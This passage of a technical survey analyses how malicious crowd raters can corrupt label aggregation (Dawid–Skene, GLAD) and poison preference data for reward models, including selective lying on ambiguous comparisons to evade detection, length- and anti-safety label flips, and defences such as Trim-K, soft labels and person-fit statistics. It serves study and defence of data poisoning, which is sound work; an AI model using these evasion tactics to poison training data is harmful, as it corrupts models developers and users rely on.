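| Miao and colleagues | Every honest vote and the aggregation method | The platform | Share of inferred answers that changed |
| Tahmasebian and colleagues | Either the right answers to their own tasks, or every honest vote and the method | The platform | Accuracy of the inferred answers |
| Chen and colleagues | Every honest vote, but not the method | The attackers | Share of correct answers that became wrong |

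### Attackers who lie where they can win

Miao and colleagues consider an attacker who controls a few accounts and wants to change as many inferred answers as possible while having Dawid–Skene rate his accounts as accurate. Contradicting a solid majority changes no answers and lowers the accounts' estimated accuracy, so he does best by agreeing with other raters on those items and lying on items whose inferred answers could easily change. He ends up voting much like a selective attacker, although the set-up doesn't restrict his lies to ambiguous items.

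The researchers added such accounts to three sets of real votes. In the first, raters said whether a smile was a Duchenne smile, in a much larger collection than the 160 photographs in GLAD's own test. In the second, they said whether two descriptions referred to the same product, and in the third, whether a tweet was positive about a company.

| Dataset | Items | Honest raters | Honest votes | Votes per item |
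|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duchenne smiles | 2,134 | 64 | 17,729 | 8.3 |
| Product pairs | 8,315 | 176 | 24,945 | 3 |
| Tweets | 1,000 | 85 | 20,000 | 20 |

Each attacker received a random selection of items, as many as the average honest rater had labelled. When 27% of the raters were malicious, the highest share tested, nearly half of the inferred answers about smiles changed, compared with less than about 30% for the product pairs and at most about 2% for the tweets. Attackers who voted at random, or who always contradicted the expected answer, had little effect even on the smiles.

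A far smaller attack also worked on the smiles. Two attackers with 250 votes each added less than 3% to the number of votes and changed more than 10% of the answers, or over 213 images. With only 500 votes, they must have found many images whose answers a vote or two could change, or changed some answers indirectly, since false votes can alter the accuracies that the model gives to honest raters.

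When attackers who chose which items to corrupt made up 5% of raters, Dawid–Skene estimated their accuracy on both possible answers to be as high as that of good honest raters in all three datasets. It estimated very low accuracy for attackers who always contradicted the expected answer, and about 0.5 for those who voted at random.

But these scores are based on answers that the attackers helped to choose. When Chen and colleagues repeated Miao and colleagues' attack and scored the raters on ten gold questions picked at random from the dataset, the attackers looked much less reliable than the honest raters. Chen and colleagues were promoting their own attack, so they had a reason to make the older one look bad, but their result fits the seven-rater example, where the attackers outscored the honest raters only on inferred answers.

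Miao and colleagues also assume that the attacker sees every honest vote, perhaps by eavesdropping on the platform's traffic. When they let him see the votes on only 30% of items, he changed fewer answers. His accounts still kept their high scores on the smiles, and he still did better than the crude attackers.

### Why the tweets barely moved

The tweets had 20 votes each and the product pairs only three. Tahmasebian and colleagues, using the same datasets, give almost equal average accuracies for the honest raters, 0.80 on the tweets and 0.79 on the product pairs. If every item in both datasets were equally hard, two extra votes against the majority would overturn or tie the answer on half of the product pairs, those with a two-to-one split, but on only about 1% of the tweets. The difference in votes per item could therefore produce a large gap between the datasets by itself.

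The smiles don't fit this explanation. They had almost three times as many votes per item as the product pairs and the same share of votes from attackers, yet more of the answers about smiles changed. This is probably because smiles are harder to judge, even for certified experts. The people who labelled them may also have been less skilled.

The limit worked out for the seven-rater example implies that extra votes can outweigh attackers who cast 27% of the votes only if honest raters are right more than about 68% of the time. Twenty votes each would therefore not have protected truly ambiguous tweets. The tweets in the experiment probably survived because they had many votes and were mostly clear. The experiment can't show how much each factor contributed, since each dataset has a single level of redundancy and its own mix of difficulty.

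Separating the two causes would require discarding most of the votes on the tweets and repeating the attack. The synthetic test in which Tahmasebian and colleagues added votes can't separate them, because its tasks didn't differ in difficulty. Wullschleger and colleagues reduced a real dataset of animal photographs to between one and four votes per image and found that their item-response models consistently beat majority vote, but their test included no attackers.

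With few votes per comparison and frequent disagreement, preference data resembles the datasets that moved, though none of these experiments used preference votes.

### What a changed answer proves

Tahmasebian and colleagues measure accuracy against the true answers because they object to counting changed answers as successes for the attacker. Some inferred answers are wrong before the attack, and when there are only two possible answers, changing a wrong one makes it right.

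The objection matters most for attacks on ambiguous items, where honest raters are often wrong. In the earlier example with five honest raters, the majority is right on 59% of the hard items. An attacker who reversed the majority's answer on every hard item would have a change rate of 100% on those items, but accuracy on them would fall only from 59% to 41%. Miao and colleagues' figure of nearly half the smiles is therefore a poor guide to the loss of accuracy.

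Chen and colleagues count only the correct answers that became wrong. This removes the false credit, but it leaves out wrong answers that the attack corrected. In the same example, the attacker would still score 100%.

### Lying on a fixed set of targets

Tahmasebian and colleagues simulated attackers who lie on every task and attackers who lie only on a fixed set of targeted tasks. The researchers call the simplest versions black-box attacks, because the attackers know nothing beyond the tasks they receive. In the simulation, though, these attackers always give a wrong answer when they intend to, so they must know the right answers.

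Dawid–Skene and LAA-S held up best against attackers who lied on every task. LAA-S is a neural network that turns all the votes on a task into one answer and is trained to reconstruct the votes from that answer. Bayesian Classifier Combination (BCC), a version of Dawid–Skene with priors on the raters' error tables, also resisted small numbers of these attackers better than majority vote did. Dawid–Skene was good at recognising them, as was GLAD in its own simulation of raters who invert their answers. The accuracy of such methods fell to zero once attackers made up more than 40–50% of raters.

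The ranking of the methods changed when the attackers lied about only 20% of the product pairs or 10% of the tweets and told the truth about the rest. The researchers chose these shares so that the damage and the differences between methods would be visible. Adding attackers raised overall accuracy, because most of their votes were correct, but lowered accuracy on the targeted tasks. Dawid–Skene and BCC lost the most accuracy on those tasks, while LAA-S and MV-Soft (a majority vote that penalises suspicious raters) lost the least.

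Dawid–Skene does badly here because an attacker who lies on only some items can still be more accurate overall than the average honest rater. An attacker who lies on 20% of the product pairs and is right on all the others has an accuracy of 0.80, slightly above the honest average of 0.79. On the tweets, he is right 90% of the time and the average honest rater 80%, so his vote multiplies the odds of the chosen answer by 9 and an honest vote by about 4. On the log scale, his vote therefore counts as much as about 1.6 honest votes, even on the tweets he lies about. His estimated accuracy would be even higher if it were based on inferred answers and the attackers had won some of the targeted items.

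The same calculation explains why Dawid–Skene and BCC eventually recovered as the attackers spread their lies over more tasks. Attackers who lie on 40% of tasks have an accuracy of 0.60, so the model gives their votes little weight, and it reverses the votes of those who lie on most tasks because their accuracy is below one half. Attackers therefore do better by lying on only a few tasks.

Tahmasebian and colleagues attribute LAA-S's resilience to the lack of an explicit score for each rater, so a good record on other tasks can't earn an attacker extra trust in the same way. Their explanation for MV-Soft is less convincing. They write that it penalises attackers who form the majority on a disputed task, but the formula in their appendix gives a smaller penalty to an answer that more raters share. A more likely reason is that MV-Soft scores raters only on tasks with conflicting answers. Correct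 votes on undisputed tasks don't help an attacker, while every targeted task on which he is in the minority counts against him.

Miao and colleagues had predicted, but not tested, that the method behind MV-Soft would miss attackers who side with the majority on other items. The targeted results count against that prediction to some extent, although MV-Soft did worse than the other methods against raters who lied about everything. The summary table ranks MV-Soft second most robust against a more elaborate targeted attack and BCC second against the simple one, but the discussion of the simple attack names BCC among the methods it hurt most.

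In the elaborate version, the attackers see every honest vote and know which method the platform uses. With few attackers, this attack did less damage to the targeted tasks than simply lying about them, because the attackers sacrificed some damage to get better scores. With more attackers, it did more damage than simply lying. The targets were 83 product pairs (1% of the total) and five tweets (0.5%), so the tweet results depend on very few items.

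These experiments confirm that a rater can gain trust with honest votes and then use it to give a few false votes more weight. They don't show what happens when the false votes fall on ambiguous items, because Tahmasebian and colleagues assumed that all tasks were equally hard for the average worker. They also left out the extensions of BCC that model task difficulty. GLAD might do worse than Dawid–Skene in this test, since it could attribute the false votes to the difficulty of the targeted tasks.

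### Attackers who pick their own items

Workers on real platforms can often choose their tasks. Chen and colleagues point out that an attacker can therefore pick items on which honest raters already disagree, where lies are easier to hide and more likely to change the result. Their attackers have the same two aims as those of Miao and colleagues, but they also choose their items and don't know which aggregation method they face. The attackers plan against one method, hoping the attack will also work against others.

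The researchers used the product pairs, the tweets and two other datasets with ten votes per item. One of these covers the order of two events (462 items), and the other covers whether one sentence implies another (800 items). In the test that included GLAD, five attackers each labelled half of the items. The table gives the share of previously correct answers that became wrong. The Dawid–Skene column refers to the full model, and ZenCrowd is essentially the one-coin version.

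| Dataset | Method the attackers planned against | Majority vote | ZenCrowd | Dawid–Skene | GLAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event order | Majority vote | 38% | 56% | 0% | 57% |
| Event order | Dawid–Skene | 22% | 27% | 27% | 27% |
| Sentence pairs | Majority vote | 26% | 99% | 0.4% | 59% |
| Sentence pairs | Dawid–Skene | 19% | 31% | 31% | 29% |
| Tweets | Majority vote | 11% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Tweets | Dawid–Skene | 9% | 13% | 14% | 13% |
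| Product pairs | Majority vote | 54% | over 99% | 6% | 2% |
| Product pairs | Dawid–Skene | 47% | 95% | 93% | 87% |

Modelling item difficulty gave GLAD no real protection when the attackers planned their attack against Dawid–Skene. GLAD did about as badly as Dawid–Skene, losing 13% of the correct answers on the tweets and 87% on the product pairs.

ZenCrowd is the better comparison for judging whether the difficulty parameter made the damage worse because, like GLAD, it gives each rater a single score. Chen and colleagues tried four planning methods on four datasets. GLAD lost fewer correct answers than ZenCrowd in eight of the sixteen combinations, lost more in seven, and tied in one. In six of the seven where GLAD lost more, the difference was one percentage point or less. In the other, the attackers planned against weighted majority vote on the tweet dataset, and GLAD lost 24% while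 ZenCrowd lost 0.2%.

Some of ZenCrowd's worst results may have little to do with disputed items. Under one attack on the product pairs, ZenCrowd lost over 99% of the correct answers, while majority vote lost 54%. ZenCrowd must therefore have been wrong on nearly all the items where the majority was still right, which would happen if the fit had settled on the reversed solution. GLAD lost 2% on the same votes, perhaps because its published prior on ability guards against the reversed solution, if Chen and colleagues kept that prior.

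The size of the attack also limits what the results show. Chen and colleagues describe the malicious raters as 2.76% of the workforce on the product pairs, but each of them labelled about 4,160 pairs, while the average honest rater labelled 142. The malicious raters therefore cast about 45% of all the votes, and if all five chose the same pair, they outnumbered its three honest raters. They cast about 20% of the votes on the event-order and sentence data and 11% on the tweets. A platform that limited the number of items per account would have stopped most of this attack.

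In a separate test with Dawid–Skene as the target, five attackers (one on the product pairs) labelled between 10% and 40% of the items. The attack beat Miao and colleagues' method on all four datasets, and its success grew with the number of items. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that the attack finds the items on which honest raters disagree. That is plausible, but they infer it from the success rate and do not report how evenly honest raters split on the chosen items.

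Next they tested the attackers' disguise on ten random gold questions, with two attackers in each dataset.

| Dataset | Attackers' accuracy | Honest raters' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Event order | 0.75 | 0.84 |
| Sentence pairs | 0.74 | 0.84 |
| Tweets | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| Product pairs | 0.91 | 0.79 |

Chen and colleagues write that the attackers appear more able than honest raters on average, but this is true in only two of the four datasets. Averaged over all four, the attackers score 0.817 and the honest raters 0.814. On a ten-question check, an honest rater whose true accuracy is 0.80 will often score 0.70 or 0.90, so the check could not reliably separate the groups in any of the datasets.

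The attack became far weaker when Chen and colleagues let the attackers see the honest votes on only 30% of the items and had them label just those. Aimed at weighted majority vote, it overturned 1.84% of the correct answers on event order, 1.39% on the sentence pairs, 0.16% on the tweets and 0.30% on the product pairs. Miao and colleagues' attack overturned at most 0.31%. These figures are closer to what a small group of raters could achieve on a real platform, although the attackers still saw other people's votes, which raters normally can't. An attacker who can recognise a divisive comparison by reading it might not need to see the votes, but neither study simulated one.

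### The evidence on difficulty models

Chen and colleagues appear to have published the only test of GLAD against attackers who choose their items. They report how many answers changed, but not the abilities GLAD estimated for the attackers or the β it estimated for the attacked items. The claim that GLAD can attribute a false vote to the item's difficulty instead of the voter's low ability is therefore still supported only by GLAD's equations and worked examples.

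Recent studies of difficulty and ambiguity have used other kinds of bad rater. Wullschleger and colleagues took their set of animal photographs, which had 20 raters, and replaced all the votes of up to half the raters with random ones. The item-response models did worse than Dawid–Skene when few raters voted randomly and better when many did. This tests robustness to noise more than to malice, and the random votes fell on easy and hard photographs alike.

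*STABLEVAL* (2026) tests malicious raters and hard items in simulated evaluations of AI systems, but in separate settings. With up to 40% adversarial raters, majority vote degraded sharply and Dawid–Skene had the lowest error. Hard items increased the error of every method. The simulation compares majority vote, Dawid–Skene and a method that averages over the probable answers, but doesn't include a model like GLAD. In *Data Poisoning Attacks and Defenses to Crowdsourcing Systems*, attackers raise the error on items they choose, but the answers are numbers, so the results don't carry over to a choice between two responses.

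*BayesJudge* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) has the model closest to preference data. It gives every comparison a strength of preference and a separate ambiguity parameter, and gives every human rater a table of error rates with three rows, for cases where A is better, B is better or the two are tied. In principle, this could represent an attacker who is honest on clear comparisons and always picks the longer response on ambiguous ones. If A always stands for the longer response, his row for ties would contain only votes for A. But the model needs raters who can report a tie, because, as the paper proves, forced choices between A and B can't reveal how often a comparison is really tied. The main simulation uses an expert and a novice as raters, so it doesn't show whether the model would detect such an attacker.

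A direct test would not be difficult with a dataset that has known answers and many votes per item, such as the tweets. One version of the data would have false votes added to the items that honest raters find most divisive, and the other would have the same number added to items chosen at random. Fitting GLAD and ZenCrowd to both versions would show whether the difficulty parameter raises the attackers' scores. Repeating the fits with three, five and twenty honest votes per tweet would show how much redundancy helps when difficulty stays the same.

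## Effect on the reward model trained from the labels

The experiments on selective attackers counted changed answers, but a developer training a reward model needs to know how those answers change the model's scores. An attacker may escape detection and still do little harm if the changed labels hardly affect the scores.

### The pull of one reversed label

Suppose the reward model is linear. It describes each response by a list of numbers called features, such as its length or politeness, and the score is a weighted sum of them. Let w be the weights and d the features of response A minus those of response B. The reward gap is g = w · d, and the Bradley–Terry formula gives A a probability of σ(g) = 1 / (1 + exp(−g)). Training minimises the logistic loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to each label. The slope of the loss with respect to the weights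 is

(σ(g) − 1) d if the label is A,

σ(g) d if the label is B.

Reversing a label from A to B therefore changes the slope by σ(g) d − (σ(g) − 1) d = d. The terms containing the reward gap g cancel, leaving only d, the difference between the two responses' features. The table gives the size of the slope under each label, as a multiple of d.

| Reward gap in favour of A | Pull towards A if the label is A | Pull towards B if the label is B | Change when the label is reversed |
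|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.98 | 1 |

On a clear comparison, the model already agrees with the honest label, so that label hardly moves the weights, while a false label moves them a lot. On a close comparison, either label moves the weights by half the feature difference d, in opposite directions. Reversing a label therefore changes the update by the same amount in both cases, provided the feature difference is the same.

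*Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* proves this for linear reward models and for a linear version of direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method that trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. In a neural network, d becomes the difference between the two scores' slopes with respect to the weights. The gap still cancels at every step, but the shift changes during training. The paper also warns that knowing the shift in the reward model isn't enough to know the change in the language model, because the language model is trained in a second stage.

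The size of d depends on why a comparison is close. Two nearly identical responses have a small d, so reversing their label has almost no effect. But a long, thorough answer and a short, direct one can also have equal scores, because the reward for thoroughness offsets the reward for brevity. Their d is large, so reversing their label strongly shifts the balance between thoroughness and brevity. Such comparisons are common because length is one of the main things raters disagree about.

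### Votes that favour the same feature

The shifts from several reversed labels add together. Their effects on the weight for length accumulate if the labels all favour longer responses, but roughly cancel if half favour longer responses and half favour shorter ones.

A bound in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* shows how much this matters. Let D be the length of the largest shift from a single label, and let μ be the largest cosine similarity, ignoring sign, between any two shifts. Then K reversed labels can change the slope by at most

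D × √(K + μK(K − 1)).

With D = 1 and 100 reversed labels, the limit is 10 if the shifts are all at right angles to each other (μ = 0) and 100 if they may all point the same way (μ = 1). A developer who knows how large a shift an attacker needs can use the formula to rule out attacks with too few reversed labels.

Kusaka and colleagues show that attackers can also choose which labels to change. With fixed features, two sets of changes produce the same reward model if their total shifts are equal. If the ambiguous comparisons are varied enough, an attacker can therefore replace all reversals on clear comparisons with reversals on ambiguous ones and still produce the same reward model.

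An attacker who can push the probability of a label up or down, but only between 0 and 1, loses little by concentrating on ambiguous comparisons. Suppose he wants longer responses to win, and length is unrelated to quality. On clear comparisons, the longer response already wins half the time, which leaves him almost no room, and loses the other half, which leaves him nearly a full label to change. On an evenly split comparison, he can always add half a label. The average is half a label either way, but his votes on ambiguous comparisons are much less likely to expose him.

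In the earlier example with seven raters, two attackers who always chose the longer response raised its share of majority wins on the 50 hard items from 50% to 81%. If the reward model has other features that predict the clear comparisons almost perfectly, those comparisons have almost no effect on the weight for length, and the hard ones determine it. The model then learns to score the longer of two equally good responses ln(0.81/0.19), or about 1.4 points, higher. If length were the only feature, the model would average over all 200 items and learn a difference of only 0.3 points. So in this example, a reward model that predicts the clear comparisons better is more vulnerable to the attack.

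### Recent attacks on preference training

Three recent attacks have been used to test how far reversed labels can move a trained model. In *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, the attacker chooses a target language model and searches for labels whose reversal would together move the trained model to it. The researchers tested this on the Stanford Human Preferences dataset, using a linear model trained by DPO on features from a small frozen network. They reversed seven of 50 labels (14%), used the resulting model as the target, and found that two search methods could each identify those seven labels. The model trained on the reversed labels ended up about 19 times as far from the model trained on the original labels as from the target.

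This confirms the arithmetic, but the test is small and easy for the attacker. It was built so that a solution existed, and the attacker knew the features of every response. The search used the direction and size of the shifts, not the closeness of the vote.

Kusaka and colleagues worked on a more realistic scale, using the RLHFPoison attack, which favours longer responses, to reverse 5% of the labels in two public datasets, PKU-SafeRLHF (73,907 comparisons) and HH-RLHF (160,800). They then applied their own method to get a similar effect with fewer reversals. The table shows how much longer three language models' answers were after DPO training on the altered labels than after training on the original labels.

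| Dataset | Model | Increase in length, 5% of labels reversed | Share of labels reversed after the reduction | Increase in length after the reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Phi-3.5-mini | 44% | 4.3% | 40% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Llama-2-7b | 29% | 4.5% | 29% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Llama-2-13b | 25% | 4.6% | 37% |
| HH-RLHF | Phi-3.5-mini | 55% | 3.5% | 27% |
| HH-RLHF | Llama-2-7b | 108% | 3.5% | 87% |
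| HH-RLHF | Llama-2-13b | 163% | 4.0% | 127% |

Some of these figures are noisy (the 163% has a standard error of 55 percentage points), but every model wrote noticeably longer answers after at most 5% of the labels were changed. RLHFPoison's quality filter, which is meant to leave the model's other behaviour intact, may favour comparisons between responses of similar quality. Kusaka and colleagues don't report how honest raters split on the comparisons RLHFPoison selected. In their synthetic tests, honest raters agree on every comparison, so none is ambiguous.

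The clearest evidence that direction matters comes from *SAFER* (2026), in which Shi, Xie and colleagues trained Llama-3.2 reward models with one and three billion parameters on about 102,000 safety comparisons. They reversed between 0.5% and 5% of the labels, chosen at random, by the gap between the two responses' scores, or by a safety score. The safety score uses a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into features that people can interpret, to measure how much more strongly safety features appear in the chosen response than in the rejected one. The next table gives the larger model's results on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models.

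| Labels reversed | How the labels were chosen | Safety score | Chat score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 94.9 | 89.1 |
| 0.5% | At random | 94.7 | 90.2 |
| 0.5% | By score gap | 93.2 | 86.6 |
| 0.5% | By safety features | 86.9 | 90.8 |
| 5% | At random | 93.9 | 84.6 |
| 5% | By score gap | 81.1 | 54.5 |
| 5% | By safety features | 75.1 | 90.5 |

Reversing about 500 labels so that they all opposed safety lowered the safety score far more than reversing about 5,000 at random, and it left the chat score intact. A developer who tracked only general quality would have missed the damage. Differences of a point or two mean little, since random poisoning raised some scores and lowered others.

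However, these labels were probably on unambiguous comparisons. Shi and colleagues reversed the labels where the chosen response was most clearly safer, and honest raters would usually agree on those comparisons. A rater who voted against them would lose most of his estimated ability. The experiment shows the effect a few hundred labels with a shared direction can have, but a selective attacker would have to find that direction among comparisons on which honest raters disagree.

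None of these three attacks picks comparisons because raters disagree about them. The theory suggests that choosing comparisons this way could work, but the size of the effect depends on how many ambiguous comparisons differ in the feature the attacker cares about. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025) studies a different attacker, who adds invented comparisons to the dataset, which an ordinary rater can't do.

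### A defence based on feature differences

Kusaka and colleagues note that earlier studies found existing defences of limited use. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) has since built a defence on the same researchers' analysis in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*. Reversing a label changes only the sign of the feature difference d, so the size of the possible shift is known before training, even if some labels are already false. Their method, Trim-K, assumes that the attacker reversed at most K labels and discards the K comparisons with the largest feature differences. A softer version keeps every comparison but gives those with large differences less weight.

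The reversed labels that Trim-K keeps can change the average slope by at most Kδ/(N − K), where N is the number of comparisons and δ is the largest possible shift among the comparisons it keeps. This bound holds whichever K labels the attacker reversed, including labels on ambiguous comparisons.

How much trimming helps depends on which labels the attacker reverses. Suppose 500 of 10,000 comparisons have a possible shift of 2, the rest have 0.5, and the attacker reverses 500 labels. If he picks the 500 largest, he can change the average slope by up to 500 × 2/10,000, or 0.10. After trimming removes those 500, he can change it by at most 500 × 0.5/9,500, or 0.026. If he had picked ordinary comparisons instead, his limit would have been 0.025 without trimming, and trimming would not have lowered it. Yang and colleagues report that trimming helps most when the reversed labels fall on high-impact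 comparisons. Because the method does not use the votes, it limits an attacker who targets ambiguous comparisons only where those comparisons also have large feature differences, as comparisons between long and short responses may.

Trimming also discards honest labels, which shifts the model even when nobody attacks. Yang and colleagues give a simple upper limit on this shift. In the example the limit is 0.125, more than the worst attack could shift the model without any defence. The limit always exceeds the worst undefended attack, because it includes the summed shifts of the K largest comparisons. Trimming is worthwhile only if the actual shift from discarding honest labels is much smaller than the limit, which is plausible if the discarded labels resemble the others.

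Shi and colleagues also tried removing comparisons, but only from data they had not poisoned. Dropping the 4% with the lowest safety scores raised the smaller model's safety score from 92.3 to 94.2, and removing more brought no further gain. They suggest that heavier filtering also discards rare borderline cases that the model learns from. If so, a developer who deleted every ambiguous comparison would lose useful data along with the false votes.

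### When wrong labels cost little

An attacker who votes against the truth on every hard item can change many labels without stopping the reward model from learning to prefer better responses. Suppose quality is a single feature, and the two responses differ in it by 0.1 in a hard comparison and by 2 in a clear one, like the values of β in the example. Reversing a hard label then shifts the weight for quality a twentieth as much as reversing a clear one, so reversing all 50 hard labels would have about the same effect as reversing two or three clear ones.

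Random errors also do limited damage. When Shi and colleagues reversed 5% of the labels at random, the larger model's safety score fell by less than a point and the smaller model's rose slightly. The chat scores fell by four to five points. But honest disagreement already produces such errors on ambiguous comparisons, and a few more with no common direction would add little.

False votes on ambiguous comparisons harm the reward model only if they consistently favor the same feature, such as length, flattery or mentions of a company's name, and the responses being compared differ in that feature.

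### Soft labels

A developer can also reduce the influence of doubtful labels by training on soft labels. If a soft label gives A a probability of q, the slope of the loss becomes (σ(g) − q) d. Changing the label from q to q′ shifts the slope by (q − q′) d, in proportion to the change in probability.

In the seven-rater example, if a hard item gets a five-to-two vote and GLAD uses the true β of 0.1, it gives the majority's answer log-odds of 0.6, or a probability of 0.65. Rounding turns this probability into 1. When the reward gap is zero, the gradient of the loss with respect to the gap has magnitude 0.5 for the rounded label and 0.15 for the soft label. Training on the soft label stops widening the gap at 0.6, while training on the rounded label keeps widening it.

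This protection depends on knowing that β is 0.1. When GLAD estimates β from the votes, attackers who vote together make an item look clearer than it is. The next table shows the effect on the 50 hard items when two attackers always choose the longer response. It keeps every ability at 2 and uses the same assumption that other features explain the clear comparisons.

| Label used for training | Average label for the longer response | Learned lead of the longer response |
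|---|---|---|
| Any of the methods below, without attackers | 0.50 | 0 |
| GLAD soft label, true β | 0.59 | 0.4 |
| Share of the seven votes | 0.64 | 0.6 |
| GLAD soft label, estimated β, no prior | 0.70 | 0.9 |
| GLAD soft label, estimated β, published prior | 0.77 | 1.2 |
| Majority answer, rounded to 0 or 1 | 0.81 | 1.4 |

Soft labels remove almost three quarters of the effect with the true β, but about a sixth with β estimated under the published prior. The simple share of votes does better than either estimated version because it never turns a five-to-two split into near-certainty. Its advantage is smaller than it appears in the table, since it also makes the labels on clear comparisons slightly less certain and so shrinks the other differences in reward.

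Han and colleagues tested soft labels on simulated data. They generated 1,024 data points with 32 strongly correlated features, computed the true probability of each answer from known coefficients, and measured how closely five training methods recovered those coefficients over 32 trials. Fitting a linear regression to the log-odds worked best, and adding noise to the log-odds made it only a little worse. Logistic regression weighted by the probabilities, which corresponds to training a reward model on soft labels, came third. Drawing each answer at random according to its probability came fourth, and always choosing the more probable answer came last. The order was the same for Bayesian estimates and for penalised maximum likelihood.

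Han and colleagues explain that using probabilities as labels regularises the model. A label of 0.63 discourages it from predicting a value near 0 or 1, and rounding the label removes this effect. Drawing the label at random keeps some of the effect because similar items receive different labels.

The experiment used the true probabilities, so it did not test how the methods perform when attackers have distorted them. In that case the best method, regression on log-odds, might be the most vulnerable, because it would fit the distorted values directly. For the five-to-two split, the log-odds are 0.6 with the true β but about 4.7 with β estimated under the published prior. Soft labels preserve the aggregation method's confidence, so they help against selective attackers only if that method correctly identifies hard comparisons.

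### One vote per comparison

Shi and colleagues describe the usual training data for reward models as triplets of a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one. Such a record doesn't show how many people voted or how they split, and many preference datasets have only one vote per comparison. GLAD can't estimate difficulty from these. If A and B are equally likely beforehand, the probability of a single vote for A is

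½ σ(αβ) + ½ (1 − σ(αβ)) = ½,

whatever the values of α and β. The votes therefore reveal nothing about a comparison's difficulty or a rater's ability. If GLAD starts from the centres of its published priors, it stays there and gives every vote a probability of 0.94 of being right, on clear and ambiguous comparisons alike. An attacker then has no score to protect. He could lie on clear comparisons too without affecting it, unless the developer checks his votes in some other way.

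Collecting one vote per comparison does have the advantage of not magnifying a bias that some raters share. Suppose 10% of raters always choose the longer response on hard comparisons, and the honest raters' votes are unrelated to length. With one vote each, the longer response wins 55% of the hard comparisons, and the reward model learns a reward lead of 0.2 for it. If the developer instead takes the majority of seven votes from the same raters, the longer response wins 61% and the lead is 0.4. Majority vote also magnifies the honest raters' slight preferences, so the attackers' relative advantage grows less than these figures suggest. In synthetic tests, Kusaka and colleagues found that the version of their attack that flips fewer labels also worked with one vote per comparison. With enough data, the reward model differed from the attacker's target by about a tenth of the change the attacker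 wanted.

Without repeated votes, the developer can still check each rater's votes against the reward model, which learns from everyone's votes on similar comparisons. But the reward gap then takes the place of β. When the gap is 4, a false vote has a loss of 4.02 and an honest vote has a loss of 0.02. When the gap is zero, both have a loss of 0.69. A rater's average loss would therefore expose someone who lies on clear comparisons, but an attacker who lies only on ambiguous ones would look much like an honest rater.

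## Tests for malicious voting within the hard items

A selective attacker can keep a good GLAD ability, pass clear gold questions and have an ordinary average loss under the reward model. Any evidence against him is in his votes on the hard comparisons and in how they correlate with other raters' votes. Several tests use these votes, but nearly all of them can also flag an honest rater whose taste consistently differs from the majority's. The calculations below use the earlier example, in which a rater of ability 2 labels 150 clear items and 50 hard ones. If he is honest, he labels 98.2% of the clear items and 55% of the hard ones correctly.

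### Person-fit statistics

Educational testers have long looked for pupils whose scores can't be trusted. Person-fit analysis checks whether one person's pattern of right and wrong answers conforms to an item response model or to the answers of a group (Tendeiro, Meijer and Niessen, 2016, *PerFit*). It uses the answers and the difficulty of each item to compute one statistic per person. Most of these statistics are sensitive to someone who fails easy questions but passes hard ones, like a pupil who copied the hard answers from a neighbour.

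The simplest test counts Guttman errors. *A Response-Time-Based Latent Response Mixture Model* defines these as item pairs in which the person got the easier item wrong and the harder one right. The honest rater misses 2.7 clear items on average and gets 27.5 hard ones right, giving about 74 such pairs. The attacker who votes falsely on every hard item has none, so his record looks more orderly than the honest rater's.

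The best-known statistic, l_z, comes from Drasgow, Levine and Williams, in *Appropriateness Measurement with Polychotomous Item Response Models and Standardized Indices*. It takes the log-probability of the person's record, subtracts the expected value and divides by the standard deviation. Sinharay (2026), in *Simplicity Above Elegance*, writes the numerator as

sum over items of (x_j − P_j) × ln(P_j / (1 − P_j)),

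where x_j is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and P_j is the predicted chance of a right answer. The logarithm acts as a weight. It is 4 on a clear item, 0.2 on a hard one and exactly zero when the person has even odds, so an error on a coin-toss item can't count against anyone.

Outfit is also insensitive to errors on hard items. It averages (x_j − P_j)² / (P_j(1 − P_j)) over the items and has an expected value of 1. For the rater in the example, an error on a clear item adds 54.6 to the sum. On a hard item, an error adds 1.2 and a right answer adds 0.8, so it makes little difference which he gives. *TopicResponse* (2016) describes outfit as sensitive to lucky guesses and careless mistakes.

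The next table assumes that the developer knows every answer, every β and the rater's true ability.

| Rater | Guttman errors | l_z | Outfit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 74 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Wrong on all 50 hard items | 0 | −0.8 | 1.06 |
| Always picks the longer response on hard items | 67 | −0.1 | 1.00 |
| Wrong on 50 clear items | 1,424 | −30 | 14.4 |

An l_z of −0.8 is unremarkable, since about a fifth of honest raters would score lower by chance. A single slip on a clear item raises an honest rater's outfit by 0.27, five times as much as the attacker's 50 false votes raise his. A developer who removed the raters with the worst outfit would therefore remove honest people who had made one or two extra careless clicks. Infit, a similar statistic that gives less weight to very surprising answers, comes closest to detecting the attacker. His infit is 1.18, but the standard deviation for honest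 raters is 0.11, so he is still within the normal range.

l_z is useless in GLAD because the developer has to estimate the rater's ability, which makes the numerator zero for every rater, as the lone attacker's example showed. Sinharay's variance formula, which corrects for the estimated ability, doesn't help. It subtracts the part of the variance that the ability estimate absorbs, which in GLAD is all of it, so the statistic becomes zero divided by zero. Adding GLAD's published prior makes the numerator α(α − 1), which depends only on the ability estimate and so adds no information about the rater.

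With the Rasch model's difficulties set to match the honest rater's accuracy, the attacker's estimated ability is 0.4 and his corrected l_z is about +4.5. This value is very extreme, but a high l_z means that the record is more orderly than the model predicts, and testers usually worry about low values. A developer who flagged both very high and very low values would catch this attacker if the answers were known. The attacker who always picks the longer response would still escape detection, because he gets about as many hard items right as an honest rater.

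*Optimal detection of certain forms of inappropriate test scores* (Drasgow and Levine, 1986) found the standardised likelihood statistics "far from optimal" for detecting spuriously low scores, such as those of people with reading problems or poor test strategies. The attacker's low score on hard items is also spurious. Misfit has many innocent causes as well. *Using Person Fit Statistics to Detect Outliers in Survey Research* lists guessing and approaching the questions differently alongside cheating.

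### Counting errors within a band of difficulty

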